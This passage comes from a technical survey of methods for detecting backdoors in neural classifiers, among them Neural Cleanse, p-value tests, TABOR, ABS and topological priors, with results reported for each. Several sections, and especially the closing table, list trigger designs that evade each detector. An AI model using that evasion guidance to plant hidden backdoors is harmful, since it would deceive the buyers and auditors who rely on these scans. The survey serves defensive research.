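The measured rates only loosely match the calculated ones, and two groups of traffic-sign models gave quite different results. But nearly all the rates are far above the 5% that a reader might expect from a test described as 95% certain. *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts* calls the choice of threshold somewhat arbitrary and reports the area under the ROC curve instead. That is a sensible way to compare detectors, but a buyer deciding whether to accept a single model still needs a threshold.

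### Few labels

The test cannot work with two labels. Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*, prove that the index is then always the same number. For masks of 10 and 500, the median is 255 and both masks are 245 away from it, so the MAD is also 245. The index is 245 / (1.4826 × 245), or 0.67, and any other pair of unequal masks gives the same result. Neural Cleanse therefore passes every two-class model as clean, including spam filters and yes-or-no medical tests.

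Three labels are enough for the index to vary, but it depends heavily on how close together the two larger masks are. Masks of 60, 100 and 110 give a MAD of 10 and an index of 2.7 for the smallest, which triggers an alarm. Masks of 10, 100 and 200 give a MAD of 90 and an index of only 0.67, even though the smallest mask is a tenth of the median.

### Many infected labels

The test also assumes that most labels are clean. Wang and colleagues checked this by planting separate triggers for several labels in one model. Detection became very difficult once more than 8 of the 43 traffic-sign labels were infected. The limits for the other models were 3 of 10 labels for MNIST, 24 of 65 for PubFig and 375 of 1,283 for YouTube Face.

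The search still worked. In the traffic-sign models, every infected label had a smaller mask than every uninfected one, and the recovered triggers looked like the planted ones. The problem was the MAD, which the outlier test uses to scale each label's distance from the median. With 43 labels, the MAD is the 22nd smallest of these distances. If 13 labels are infected and lie far from the median, the MAD becomes the 22nd smallest distance among the 30 clean labels, which is well above their middle value. The infected labels also lower the median, bringing it closer to their own mask sizes.

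Wang and colleagues argue that an attacker who values stealth will not plant many backdoors, but their experiments suggest that an attacker may lose little by planting many. The MNIST, traffic-sign and PubFig models could hold a trigger for every label without losing accuracy. Only the YouTube Face model's triggers became less reliable, once they covered more than 15.6% of the labels. Wang and colleagues suggest that a defender who suspects such an attack could inspect the recovered patterns by eye or retrain the model against all of them. When all 43 traffic-sign labels were infected, this retraining cut the average attack success rate to 2.83%.

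### Large triggers and deep networks

A larger planted trigger usually means a larger recovered one. On 32-by-32 traffic-sign images, Wang and colleagues enlarged a white square trigger from 4 by 4 pixels to 16 by 16. Beyond 14 by 14, about 19% of the image, the infected label's mask was no longer unusually small, and the label's anomaly index dropped below 2.

The largest trigger the test can detect depends on the size of the clean labels' masks. Wang and colleagues expect these masks to be larger in models with many labels, where an image has to change more to be classified differently. They could detect triggers covering up to 39% of the image in YouTube Face, but only up to 18% in MNIST. Complicated patterns hindered detection less than large triggers did. When each pixel of the square trigger had a random colour, the test still detected the backdoor in all four models they tried.

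*Pick your Poison* (2023) points out that an attacker who knows the test can choose a trigger with a norm above the threshold, and proposes scoring models by a difference in success rates instead. *Revealing Perceptible Backdoors, without the Training Set* (2019) also replaces trigger size, using the largest share of images that a pattern can make the model misclassify.

The verdict also depends on the network's architecture. Qiu and colleagues trained one clean and one backdoored model for each of four large architectures on each of two tasks, with a trigger covering 3.5% of the image. Neural Cleanse classified both models correctly in only one of the eight pairs. It flagged both models in two pairs and neither in the other five. The gap between clean and backdoored scores tended to narrow as the networks got deeper. Qiu and colleagues suspect that deeper networks extract more abstract features,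 which makes the trigger harder to recover, but they do not test this explanation.

### Order-statistic p-values

A standard way to handle many comparisons at once is to work out how extreme the most extreme value would be by chance alone. Xiang and colleagues built their 2019 detector on this idea.

They look for a faint change added to the whole image, whereas Neural Cleanse looks for a patch that overwrites part of it. They search each pair of victim and target labels separately, stopping once the change makes the model assign the target label to at least 80% of the victim label's images. A model with K labels yields K(K − 1) trigger sizes, which is 90 for CIFAR-10, compared with ten from Neural Cleanse. The defender therefore has more data on what is normal for the model.

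The method then takes the reciprocal, r, of each size, so that an unusually small change becomes an unusually large value. Next it estimates how r is distributed for clean pairs. A single target label can account for at most K − 1 of the values, so the method sets aside the nine largest and fits a Gamma distribution, a standard lopsided shape for positive numbers, to the other 81. Some of the nine may also be clean, so the clean values may extend past the cut-off. Xiang and colleagues therefore fit the distribution on the condition that values lie below the cut-off, and then extend the curve beyond it.

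If G(r) is the share of clean pairs with a value below r, the probability that the largest of K(K − 1) clean values would be at least as large as the one observed is

$$p = 1 - G(r_{\max})^{K(K-1)}$$

The detector reports a backdoor if p is below a chosen threshold, usually 0.05. Suppose the largest of 90 values is one that only one clean pair in 1,000 would exceed. Then p is 1 − 0.999⁹⁰, or 8.6%, and the model passes, even though the value would look very suspicious on its own. If only one clean pair in 10,000 would exceed it, p is 0.9% and the model fails. The formula requires a more extreme value as the number of labels grows, unlike a fixed threshold of 2.

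Xiang and colleagues tested the method on four groups of 25 CIFAR-10 models. One group had a trigger of four slightly altered pixels and a single victim class. Two had a chessboard pattern too faint to see, one with a single victim class and the other with nine. The fourth group was clean.

| Method | Four pixels, one victim | Chessboard, one victim | Chessboard, nine victims | Clean models passed |
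|---|---|---|---|---|
| p-value | 92% | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| p-value, curve fitted to all 90 values | 48% | 44% | 52% | 100% |
| Neural Cleanse, standard penalty | 36% | 16% | 100% | 84% |

The second row shows why the method leaves the largest values out of the fit. Including the infected pairs would stretch the curve to cover them, and they would no longer look like outliers.

Neural Cleanse searches for a pattern that works on every class. Its poor results in the first two columns come largely from that search, so they are weak evidence about the outlier test. The comparison also favoured Xiang and colleagues' method because the triggers were the faint, added kind it was designed to find. The basic version of their method failed on patches that overwrite the image, and they needed a variant that searches the network's internal features.

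In theory, the threshold on p is also the false-alarm rate, so a threshold of 0.2 should flag about five of the 25 clean models, but five versions of the method each flagged at most two. In the version shown in the table, the average p-value for clean models was 0.59 instead of the expected 0.5, because real values fell in the upper tail less often than the Gamma curve predicts. This error reduced false alarms here, but a poor fit on another task could increase them. The formula also wrongly treats the 90 values as independent. Xiang and colleagues found that a trigger planted for one victim class often worked on others too, so pairs with the same target tend to have similar sizes.

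Some pairs of classes have small trigger sizes because the model already confuses them. If 10% of one class's clean images already get the other class's label, the search can succeed with a smaller change. Xiang and colleagues correct for this by plotting the share of misclassified images against the size of the change as the search proceeds. They fit a curve to the points, estimate the size of change that would account for the initial confusion, and add it to the size the search found. They concede that two classes can be very similar even though the model rarely confuses them, and the correction does not help with such pairs.

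*Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Detection* (2020) uses a variant that first computes one p-value per label, fitting the curve each time to the pairs with other targets. It then corrects for choosing the smallest of the K results:

$$p = 1 - (1 - p_{\min})^K$$

For a model with ten labels, a smallest p-value of 0.01 becomes 0.096, which is no longer below 0.05.

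### Expected transferability

Calculating a p-value still requires enough clean labels to estimate what is normal, and a two-class model may have none, since an attacker can target both classes. In *Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios*, Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2022) instead test each class separately, measuring whether a change that makes the model misclassify one image also does so for others.

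The expected transferability (ET) of class i is the probability that a near-smallest change that flips the model's label for one random image from the class also flips it for another. In a clean model, the smallest change for an image exploits the details of that image and will often leave another image's label unchanged. In a backdoored model, the smallest change may well be the trigger or something close to it, which also works on other images from the class.

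The method sets the threshold at one half for every model. To see where this comes from, consider two random images from the class. Let $P_{MT}$ be the probability that each image's change works on the other (mutual transfer), and $P_{NT}$ the probability that neither does (no transfer). In the remaining cases exactly one change works, and by symmetry it is equally likely to be either. So

$$ET = P_{MT} + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - P_{MT} - P_{NT}) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(P_{MT} - P_{NT})$$

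ET is above one half exactly when more pairs transfer both ways than not at all. For example, ET is 0.2 if 10% of pairs transfer both ways and 70% not at all, and 0.94 if 90% transfer both ways and 2% not at all.

The equation holds for any model, but the claim that clean models stay below one half is empirical. Xiang and colleagues expect more than half of all pairs in a clean model to show no transfer, which would be enough to keep ET below one half. They cite work on universal perturbations, such as the faint overlays of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, which have to be much larger than a change made for one image. They also tested 50 pairs of images on a clean classifier from each of six datasets. For most pairs, the smallest change that worked on both images was larger than the smallest change for either one alone. A clean model with a strong natural trigger could still break the rule,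 because one small pattern would then work on many images.

To estimate ET, the defender needs about 20 clean images per class. For each image, the program starts from a random point, searches for a small change that flips the image, and lists which of the other images the same change also flips. It repeats the search from new starting points until four searches in a row add no image to the list. The estimate is the share of other images on the list, averaged over all the images.

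Xiang and colleagues made 145 two-class tasks from pairs of classes in the six datasets, and trained clean and backdoored models on them. When the search looked for faint added changes, the test caught 136 of 145 backdoored models and flagged none of the 145 clean ones. When it looked for patches, the test caught 103 of 105 backdoored models but flagged 14 of the 145 clean ones, or about 10%. A defender who does not know the type of trigger would have to run both searches and accept the false alarms of both.

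They also checked whether the older measures would have worked as well. Within any one dataset, mask norms generally separated infected classes from clean ones. But a threshold that worked for 32-by-32 images did not work for 96-by-96 images, where all masks were larger. Only ET had a range of thresholds that worked on every dataset, and that range included one half.

The method extends to models with more labels if the defender treats all classes other than the suspected target as one. This also helps when many labels are infected, because the method does not judge labels against each other. On CIFAR-10, models with one, two and three backdoors had maximum ET values of 0.91, 0.92 and 0.87, and a clean model scored 0. On CIFAR-100, the clean model scored 0.27 and the backdoored ones at least 0.95. The margin was narrower on STL-10, where a model with one backdoor scored 0.65. These figures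 come from a single model in each condition, so they are weak evidence of how often the test would fail.

### Thresholds in recent detectors

Detectors published in 2025 and 2026 still use both fixed thresholds and p-values. *CSO-LLM* (2026) describes a detector for language models used as classifiers that uses one or the other depending on the number of classes. When there are enough classes, the detector sets aside the most extreme score, fits a distribution to the others and reports a backdoor if the order-statistic p-value is below 0.05. When there are too few, it compares the top score with a fixed threshold.

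*CLIP-Inspector* returns to means and standard deviations. It scores each class by how well its recovered trigger works and how easily the search found it, then flags the model if the top class is at least two standard deviations above the mean. As in the five-label example, an extreme value inflates the standard deviation, so with four classes or fewer, no class can be two standard deviations from the mean. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, worked with two classes, positive and negative film reviews, and subtracted one class's scores from the other's. The differences separated five backdoored models from five clean ones, but the researchers drew the dividing line on a plot of those same ten models.

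Yang and colleagues focus on the score that goes into the test. They argue that a class with strong features of its own can look extreme in a clean model, so their search penalises patterns that resemble genuine members of the target class. With Neural Cleanse, the penalty helped only a little. The share of clean models flagged rose from 28% to 30% on CIFAR-10, but fell from 38% to 26% on traffic signs and from 90% to 72% on the TinyImageNet subset.

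It worked better with the detector that Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022) introduced in *MM-BD*, which ignores trigger size and measures how far any input can push a label's score above the next highest one. The detector's false-alarm rates on the three tasks fell from 14%, 24% and 22% to 4%, 14% and 12%. The last two are still high for a buyer who expects nearly all models to be clean.

Defenders who have other models of the same kind can set a threshold without assuming a distribution. They can run the scanner on known clean models and choose the threshold so that few of them score above it. *CBD* (2023) does this with conformal prediction, which ranks a new score among those of known clean models, and derives a bound on the false-alarm rate. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) uses a pool of clean and poisoned models and picks the threshold that maximises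 the gap between the share of poisoned models caught and the share of clean models flagged.

Li and colleagues object that a defender who already has a clean model for the task could simply use it. The objection is strong for a single buyer but weaker for an auditor who has to check models from many suppliers. Reference models also have to resemble the model under test. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a detector that examines changes in a model's weights, with a threshold based on clean models that all shared one training recipe. Two of six other clean models exceeded the threshold, by 5% and 6%, and their only unusual feature was a learning rate a quarter of the standard one. Rescaling each model's weight changes to a common size removed both false alarms.

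## Objective functions that steer the search towards plausible triggers

An outlier test can only compare the patterns the search produces, so several groups have tried to reduce false alarms during the search itself. They add terms to the objective that penalise patterns an attacker would be unlikely to use.

### Patterns that a size penalty lets through

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *TABOR*, trained one clean and one backdoored traffic-sign classifier, ran the basic search on both, and looked for what the unwanted patterns had in common. Some lay scattered across the image or covered much of it, and the large ones typically did not overlap the planted trigger at all. Others were compact and about the right size but sat on top of the sign, hiding the part that mattered. Even the correct pattern was too big, because it covered the planted trigger and some surrounding pixels as well.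 (The equation they give for this search leaves out the size penalty, which may explain some of the oversized patterns.)

A small pattern can also produce the target label by resembling part of an object in the target class. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *ABS*, trained a CIFAR-10 classifier to label any image with a yellow rectangle as an airplane. For that label, Neural Cleanse recovered something close to the rectangle 60% of the time and a shape that Liu and colleagues interpreted as a wing 40% of the time, depending on the random starting point. For the uninfected label "deer", it produced what looked like an antler.

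Guo and colleagues point out that gradient descent will settle on some pattern for every label of every model, because a neural network's loss has many local optima. They therefore penalise the unwanted optima in the objective function.

### TABOR's four penalties

TABOR keeps the mask m, the pattern Δ and the cross-entropy term of the basic search, and adds four penalties:

$$\sum_{x \in X} \ell\big(y_t, f(x')\big) + R_1 + R_2 + R_3 + R_4$$

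R₁ acts against oversized patterns:

$$R_1 = \lambda_1 E(m) + \lambda_2 E\big((1-m)\odot\Delta\big)$$

Here ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel, and E is the elastic net, the sum of a list's L1 and L2 norms. The first part replaces Neural Cleanse's penalty on the mask. The second part penalises colour in the pattern where the mask is closed or only partly open. A white pattern pixel of value 1 leaves 0.5 to penalise under a mask value of 0.5 and nothing under a mask value of 1, so this part favours masks that are either fully open or empty.

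R₂ acts against scattered patterns:

$$R_2 = \lambda_3\, s(m) + \lambda_4\, s\big((1-m)\odot\Delta\big)$$

$$s(m) = \sum_{i,j}(m_{i,j}-m_{i,j+1})^2 + \sum_{i,j}(m_{i,j}-m_{i+1,j})^2$$

The function s adds up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels. For a mask whose values are all 0 or 1, it counts the places where a masked pixel touches an unmasked one. A solid four-by-four square in the middle of the image scores 16, while 16 isolated pixels score 64. The same square in a corner scores only 8, because two of its sides lie on the image's edge, so the term also favours patterns in corners. It penalises faint changes only slightly. If the 16 isolated pixels have mask values of 0.1, their score drops to 0.64.

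R₃ acts against patterns that work by covering the object:

$$R_3 = \lambda_5\, \ell\big(y, f(x \odot (1-m))\big)$$

One term in the objective tests whether the model still gives the image its true label y when the area under the mask is blacked out. A patch over the number on a speed-limit sign fails this test because the model cannot identify the sign without those pixels. A patch in the corner usually passes.

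R₄ discourages extra pixels around a correct trigger. Guo and colleagues derived it from explanation methods, which identify the parts of an input that a network relied on for its answer. One kind looks for a small set of pixels that produces the same answer when the rest of the image is black. If a trigger works on any image, its pixels should be the explanation for every stamped image. A defender could therefore stamp the recovered pattern on many images, run an explanation method on each, and keep the pixels that most of the explanations share.

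To save computation, Guo and colleagues built this idea into the objective by requiring the explanation's mask to equal the trigger's mask. Wherever a mask value is 0 or 1, the product m(1 − m) is zero, so the underlying image cancels out and only the trigger remains:

$$R_4 = \lambda_6\, \ell\big(y_t, f(m \odot \Delta)\big)$$

The term is small when the network assigns the target label to the trigger alone on a black background. The cancellation is only approximate during the search, when mask values lie between 0 and 1.

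None of the four terms rules out a pattern that depicts a feature of the target class. If the target class is deer, for example, the network may well classify an antler on a black background as a deer, so R₄ could even favour it. An antler in the corner also leaves the original object visible, which satisfies R₃.

The penalties make narrow assumptions about the attacker. Guo and colleagues consider only geometric shapes and common symbols near a corner of the image, because they argue that a trigger in the middle would hide something a person needs to see. They also state that the defender needs only the model's output probabilities, but they solve the problem by gradient descent, which normally requires the weights.

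The six weights, λ₁ to λ₆, start small. The program multiplies them all by a fixed factor when the pattern's success rate reaches a threshold and divides them by the same factor otherwise, until the penalties stop changing. Guo and colleagues tried every combination of two values per weight on one backdoored traffic-sign model, and the recovered trigger hardly changed.

### Scoring a recovered trigger

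In the outlier test, TABOR replaces the mask norm with a quality score for each label's trigger, in which lower is more suspicious:

$$A = \log\frac{\lVert F\rVert_1}{d^2} + \log\frac{s(F)}{d(d-1)} - \log \mathrm{acc}_{att} - \log \mathrm{acc}_{crop} - \log \mathrm{acc}_{exp}$$

F has a 1 at each pixel where the mask times the pattern is above zero, and d is the image width in pixels. The first two terms measure the trigger's size and scatter. The other three use success rates on clean images: how often the stamped image gets the target label (att), how often the image keeps its true label once the area under the trigger is blacked out (crop), and how often the important features alone produce the expected label (exp).

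With natural logarithms, a solid four-by-four trigger in the corner of a 32-by-32 image, with all three rates at 100%, scores log(16/1,024) + log(8/992), or about −9.0. A false trigger of 60 isolated pixels, with rates of 99%, 90% and 30%, scores about −2.9. More than half of the difference comes from scatter and the success rates, which a mask norm does not measure.

TABOR then applies the same median-based outlier test as Neural Cleanse to these scores and reports the outlying labels. In a clean model, every label's trigger should score similarly poorly, so there should be no outliers. A mask norm cannot fall below zero, which limits how extreme a small one can look, but the logarithms in TABOR's scores have no lower limit.

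If a network represents black as 0, the formula does not count black trigger pixels towards the size or the scatter, even though Guo and colleagues used black squares in some of their tests.

### Results against Neural Cleanse

Guo and colleagues trained 20 backdoored models on German traffic signs and 20 on a 50-class subset of ImageNet. Half the models used a plain square in the top left or bottom right corner as the trigger, and half used the Firefox logo in the top right or bottom left. Each trigger came in five sizes, from 6 by 6 to 14 by 14 pixels on the 32-by-32 traffic signs and from 20 by 20 to 100 by 100 on the 224-by-224 ImageNet pictures.

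*TABOR* (2019) reports that Neural Cleanse missed the backdoor in 14 of the 20 backdoored traffic-sign models and named only a wrong label in one more. It also missed the backdoor in 18 of the 20 backdoored ImageNet models and flagged the clean traffic-sign model as backdoored. In the same results, TABOR found the infected label in all 40 backdoored models.

Neural Cleanse performed surprisingly poorly. It missed all five white squares in the bottom right corner of the traffic signs, including the smallest, at 6 by 6 pixels, although Wang and colleagues had used it to detect white squares of up to 14 by 14 pixels on the same dataset. Some of the difference between the two methods may therefore come from how Guo and colleagues trained their models or ran Neural Cleanse.

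A later conference version, *Towards Inspecting and Eliminating Trojan Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* by Guo, Wang and colleagues, separates the effect of the search from that of the score. It compares three methods on 100 backdoored models from five datasets: Neural Cleanse, Neural Cleanse's triggers with TABOR's new score, and the full TABOR method. The table gives the number of models, out of 20 per dataset, in which each method flagged the infected label.

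| Dataset | Neural Cleanse | Neural Cleanse with TABOR's score | TABOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 16 | 19 | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 5 | 11 | 20 |
| ImageNet | 2 | 15 | 20 |
| LFW (faces) | 16 | 19 | 20 |
| YouTube Face | 15 | 18 | 20 |
| Total | 54 | 82 | 100 |

Of the 46 extra detections, 28 came from better scoring and 18 from better searching. TABOR also flagged at least one uninfected label in 11 of the 100 models. The researchers regard such errors as harmless, for the same reason Wang and colleagues gave for Neural Cleanse.

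The conference version has a simpler objective. It keeps R₁, drops the penalties for scattered and covering patterns, and moves the explanation step to after the search. This step looks for a smaller mask m̂ that keeps only the pixels needed for the target label. The new score uses the amount that this pruning removes:

$$A = \log\frac{\lVert m\rVert_1 - \lVert \hat{m}\rVert_1}{d^2} - \log \mathrm{acc}_{att}$$

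Pruning should remove little of a real trigger. On a 32-by-32 image, a mask that always works scores about −6.2 if it shrinks from 20 to 18, and about −3.4 if it shrinks from 60 to 25. The score now depends on how much of the trigger is superfluous rather than on its size, so a large planted trigger can still stand out.

It is hard to tell which objective produced TABOR's reported results. Both versions of the paper use the F1 score to measure how well recovered triggers match planted ones. The score combines precision, the share of the recovered mask that lies on the planted trigger, with recall, the share of the planted trigger that the mask recovers. The conference version gives TABOR averages of 0.638 on traffic signs and 0.424 on ImageNet. The individual results in the 2019 version average to the same figures, although that version describes a different objective. Guo and colleagues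 left testing each penalty separately to future work.

The corresponding averages for Neural Cleanse are 0.447 and about 0.1, so TABOR's triggers match the real ones better overall. The match can still be very poor when TABOR identifies the infected label correctly. It did so in the ImageNet model with a 20-by-20 logo in the bottom left corner, but only 4.8% of the recovered mask lay on the logo, and the mask covered only 1.1% of the logo. Under the 2019 version's definition, a pattern with almost no overlap is an incorrect trigger even if it is for the right label.

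Better triggers made repair more effective. Before retraining, the planted triggers in the traffic-sign models worked 99.9% of the time. Retraining against the detected patterns cut this to 75.5% with Neural Cleanse and 1.5% with TABOR. On ImageNet, the rates after retraining were 89.6% with Neural Cleanse and 5.8% with TABOR.

When a model had two triggers for the same target, TABOR and Neural Cleanse each recovered only one. After the models were retrained to resist the recovered trigger, TABOR found the other one in the traffic-sign model but not in the ImageNet model. Neural Cleanse did not find it in either model.

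The evidence on false alarms is limited because each dataset had only one clean model. TABOR flagged none of these five models. Neural Cleanse flagged the clean traffic-sign model in both versions of the paper and the clean ImageNet model only in the later one. TABOR takes two to three times as long as Neural Cleanse.

### ABS: starting from a suspicious neuron

Whereas TABOR describes what a trigger should look like, ABS (Artificial Brain Stimulation) uses an assumption about what a backdoor does inside the network. Liu and colleagues argue that training on stamped images makes one or a few neurons detect the trigger, and that these neurons must override everything else in the image because the trigger has to work on any input. They named the method after a technique that applies electric current to parts of the brain and observes the response.

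The defender needs the model's weights and one clean image per label. ABS runs an image through the network and picks a neuron. It holds the other neurons in that layer at their observed values, varies the chosen neuron's output, and records how each label's score changes. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a neuron has an output of 20 on an ordinary image. Raising it to about 70 lifts the score for "car" from 0.1 to 1.2 and changes the predicted label, although the image contains no car.

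Calculating these curves exactly could take time exponential in the number of layers, so ABS samples them, taking extra samples where the curve bends. It then measures how much each neuron can raise each label's score. For each label, it takes the smallest increase across the images, because a neuron that detects a trigger should work on all of them. It ranks neurons by the difference between their largest and second-largest increases across labels, because a neuron that raises two labels equally probably detects a feature that both classes share. ABS treats the ten highest-ranked neurons as suspects.

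For each suspect n, ABS searches for a mask and pattern that excite that neuron and leave the rest of the layer alone, minimising

$$w_1 D - w_2\, a_n(x') + w_3 \lVert m\rVert_1 - w_4\, \mathrm{SSIM}(x, x')$$

where a_n is the suspect's output on the stamped image, D is the change in the outputs of the other neurons in its layer, and SSIM is a standard measure of how similar two images look. A large extra penalty applies if the mask exceeds a set size. The target label does not appear in this formula. It enters only through the choice of neuron, although the code for the TrojAI competition added a term that raises the target label's score directly.

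This search also checks the suspected neurons. Liu and colleagues argue that neurons in a clean network respond to overlapping parts of the image, so a pattern that strongly excites one neuron also excites others, and their combined effect spoils the result. A neuron that detects a trigger is easier to excite on its own.

ABS uses 30% of the clean images to build the pattern and the rest to test it. It outputs the pattern and the share of test images that the pattern sends to one label. The original paper calls a model backdoored if this share is an outlier compared with results from 100 randomly chosen neurons. Qiu and colleagues describe the released code as using a fixed threshold of 88% instead.

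Liu and colleagues tested 177 backdoored and 144 clean models across seven architectures and six datasets. The recovered patterns worked on at least 90% of test images in all but one combination of backdoored model and trigger type, and on 100% in most combinations. The exception was a traffic-sign detector with a bomb-shaped trigger, where the pattern worked on 77% of images, so a threshold of 88% would miss this backdoor. Patterns recovered from the clean models worked on at most 80% of images.

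They also compared ABS with Neural Cleanse, using triggers that covered about 6% of the image:

| Model | Neural Cleanse, one image per label | Neural Cleanse, full training set | ABS, one image per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 27% | 60% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet110 | 7% | 73% | 100% |
| Traffic signs, VGG | 22% | 60% | 99% |
| Traffic signs, ResNet110 | 33% | 67% | 98% |

The columns measure slightly different things. The Neural Cleanse column gives the share of backdoored models in which it identified the right label, while the ABS column gives the average success rate of the recovered patterns, which Liu and colleagues treat as a detection rate. ABS has a clearer advantage in speed on models with many labels, because it does not search for each label separately. It scanned a traffic-sign ResNet110 in 26 minutes, compared with 14 hours for Neural Cleanse. On a face recognition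 model with 2,622 labels, ABS took about five hours, while Neural Cleanse had not finished after 96 hours.

Liu and colleagues also scanned 30 age and gender classifiers from a public repository without knowing their history. One recovered pattern made an age classifier assign 88% of test images to the 25-to-32 group, whereas the patterns for the other 14 age classifiers reached at most 57%. They call that model suspicious, or at least faulty, but the scan could not establish whether it contained a trojan or an ordinary fault.

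The weak point of ABS is its assumption that exciting one neuron is enough to reveal a backdoor. Liu and colleagues tried to defeat ABS by training models to spread the backdoor across many neurons. ABS still caught all of these models, but it had to examine 40 candidate neurons instead of ten. *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses* (2020) describes a simpler attack that ABS does not detect, in which the backdoor responds only when an image contains both a yellow triangle and a red square. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) adds that ABS also fails when a model has several triggers for one label. ABS can stimulate groups of neurons together, but the number of possible groups grows too quickly to try them all.

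### A preference for connected patterns

Hu, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Trigger Hunting with a Topological Prior for Trojan Detection*, return to the appearance of the trigger, specifically the number of separate pieces it has. Like the basic search, their method starts from a model and clean images, but it adds two terms to the objective. One favours masks with few pieces, and the other favours patterns that differ from those already found.

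Counting pieces is awkward for gradient descent because the count changes in whole-number jumps. Persistent homology, a branch of mathematics that tracks shapes across a range of thresholds, offers a smoother measure. For example, a row of five pixels might have mask values 0.9, 0.8, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.6. As a threshold falls from 1 to 0 and the pixels above it are kept, one piece appears at 0.9 and another at 0.7, and they join at 0.1. The second piece therefore lasts from 0.7 to 0.1, a lifetime of 0.6. The search can lower a penalty on the lifetimes of all pieces except the longest-lived one by fading the second piece or filling the gap between the two.

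A penalty on pieces is looser than TABOR's smoothness penalty. A solid four-by-four square in the middle of the image scores 16 under TABOR's measure because it has edges, and a long thin line of the same area scores higher. The penalty on pieces is zero for both, so the search can find a connected trigger of any shape.

The term that favours differences addresses the starting-point problem that Harikumar and colleagues found, where one model yields several distinct patterns that all work. The search runs for several rounds and returns a varied set of candidates. Hu and colleagues say that this variety lets the method work when the defender does not know the target label. They report substantially better detection on synthetic models and TrojAI's public ones. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, which calls the method TopoTrigger, shows that recovered triggers are more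 compact with the topological term. In ablation tests, which remove one part of a method at a time, both terms contributed to detection.

### Optimising pixels without a mask

Tao and colleagues attribute many poor triggers to the multiplication of mask and pattern, and not to a missing description of the attacker. Their version takes the same inputs and gives the same output as the basic search, but it has no mask. Each colour value has one variable for brightening, b⁺, and one for darkening, b⁻:

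$$x' = \mathrm{clip}\Big(x + \tfrac{255}{2}\big(\tanh b^{+} + 1\big) - \tfrac{255}{2}\big(\tanh b^{-} + 1\big)\Big)$$

Clipping keeps the result within the valid range of 0 to 255. The tanh curve makes most changes either negligible or very large. The pixel brightens by less than one level when b⁺ is −3, by about 127 levels when it is 0, and by about 254 when it is 3. The curve is flat at both ends, so once a pixel's change is close to zero, it tends to stay there.

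A single tanh running from full darkening to full brightening would put "no change" at the steepest part of the curve, where the search is unlikely to settle. Using two curves, one for darkening and one for brightening, solves this because each flattens out near zero change.

The objective is the cross-entropy for the target label plus a weight α times

$$\sum_{i,j}\max_c \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\tanh\tfrac{b^{+}_{i,j,c}}{10} + 1\Big) + \sum_{i,j}\max_c \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\tanh\tfrac{b^{-}_{i,j,c}}{10} + 1\Big)$$

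Taking the largest value across the three colour channels makes the penalty closer to a count of altered pixels than a total of colour changes. Dividing b⁺ by 10 stretches the penalty curve. At b⁺ = −3 the image has hardly changed, but the penalty for that pixel is still about 0.35, so the search keeps lowering b⁺. The program adjusts α as it runs to balance the trigger's success against its size.

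Tao and colleagues searched a clean ImageNet classifier for a pattern that makes it label sea turtles as kangaroos. Neural Cleanse took nine minutes to find one that changed about 27,000 pixels, more than half the image, and worked on 28% of unseen turtles. Keeping only the 822 strongest pixels reduced this to 22%. Their own method took four minutes to find an 822-pixel pattern that worked on 70%. Across their ImageNet tests, its triggers were about a hundredth of the size of Neural Cleanse's, succeeded 20% more often on average, and were 2.73 times as robust to image transformations.

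The kangaroo pattern is a natural trigger, so a better search shrinks false triggers as well as real ones. This could narrow the size gap that an outlier test relies on, because Neural Cleanse already recovers small planted squares at close to their true size, leaving them less room to shrink. But a search that avoids poor local optima should also reduce random variation between labels, which would make a real outlier clearer.

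Tao and colleagues also tried a faster version that replaces the tanh curves in the stamping formula with straight lines. This version worked just as well for natural triggers in clean models, but they needed the full version to recover planted triggers. They suspect that learning both the ordinary task and the backdoor gives a network more complicated boundaries between classes, which require a smoother objective.

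### What each assumption can hide

Every preference in the objective is also a guide for an attacker who wants to avoid detection.

| Method | What it assumes about a planted trigger | A trigger that breaks the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| TABOR (2019) | Compact, away from the main object, effective on a black background | A patch over the object, or one that works only on a particular class |
| ABS | One neuron is enough to raise the target label | Two shapes that work only together |
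| Topological prior | Few separate pieces | Several small patches spread over the image |
| Pixel-level search | Few altered pixels | A colour filter over the whole image |

Some of these triggers are easy to make. With a label-specific backdoor, TABOR's R₄ could steer the search away from the real trigger, because a black background contains no object from the victim class. The ABS tests included a trigger made of several pieces, which the network learned as reliably as a single patch. A strong preference for connected patterns could distort such a trigger. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* argues more broadly that limits on a trigger's size in pixels fail when the trigger is a change of image style.

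Guo and colleagues concede that an attacker could evade TABOR with a very large trigger or one that covers the object, but argue that people or a separate program could spot such triggers in the inputs. Such checks help a defender who monitors the model in use, but not a buyer who has to decide whether to accept it. For triggers that break TABOR's assumptions, they suggest using Neural Cleanse's search with TABOR's new score. This combination found 82 of 100 backdoors in their tests.

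No method is clearly best in later comparisons. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that another reconstruction method, NNoculation, outperformed both Neural Cleanse and ABS when the attacker could choose any size and position for the trigger. *BEAGLE* (2023) lists TABOR and K-Arm among the search methods and concludes that a method that works against one attack may fail against another.

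The topological prior has the best support in the 2026 TrojAI report, because the ablation tests isolate its contribution. TABOR's scoring has held up better than its full list of penalties, two of which its own inventors dropped. ABS remains a fast way to find backdoors that depend on one neuron, but passing ABS is weak evidence that a model is clean if the attacker knew of the method. The pixel-level search makes the fewest assumptions about a trigger's shape or position, so its performance suffers least when an attacker chooses an unusual patch.

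## Searching for triggers that are not small patches

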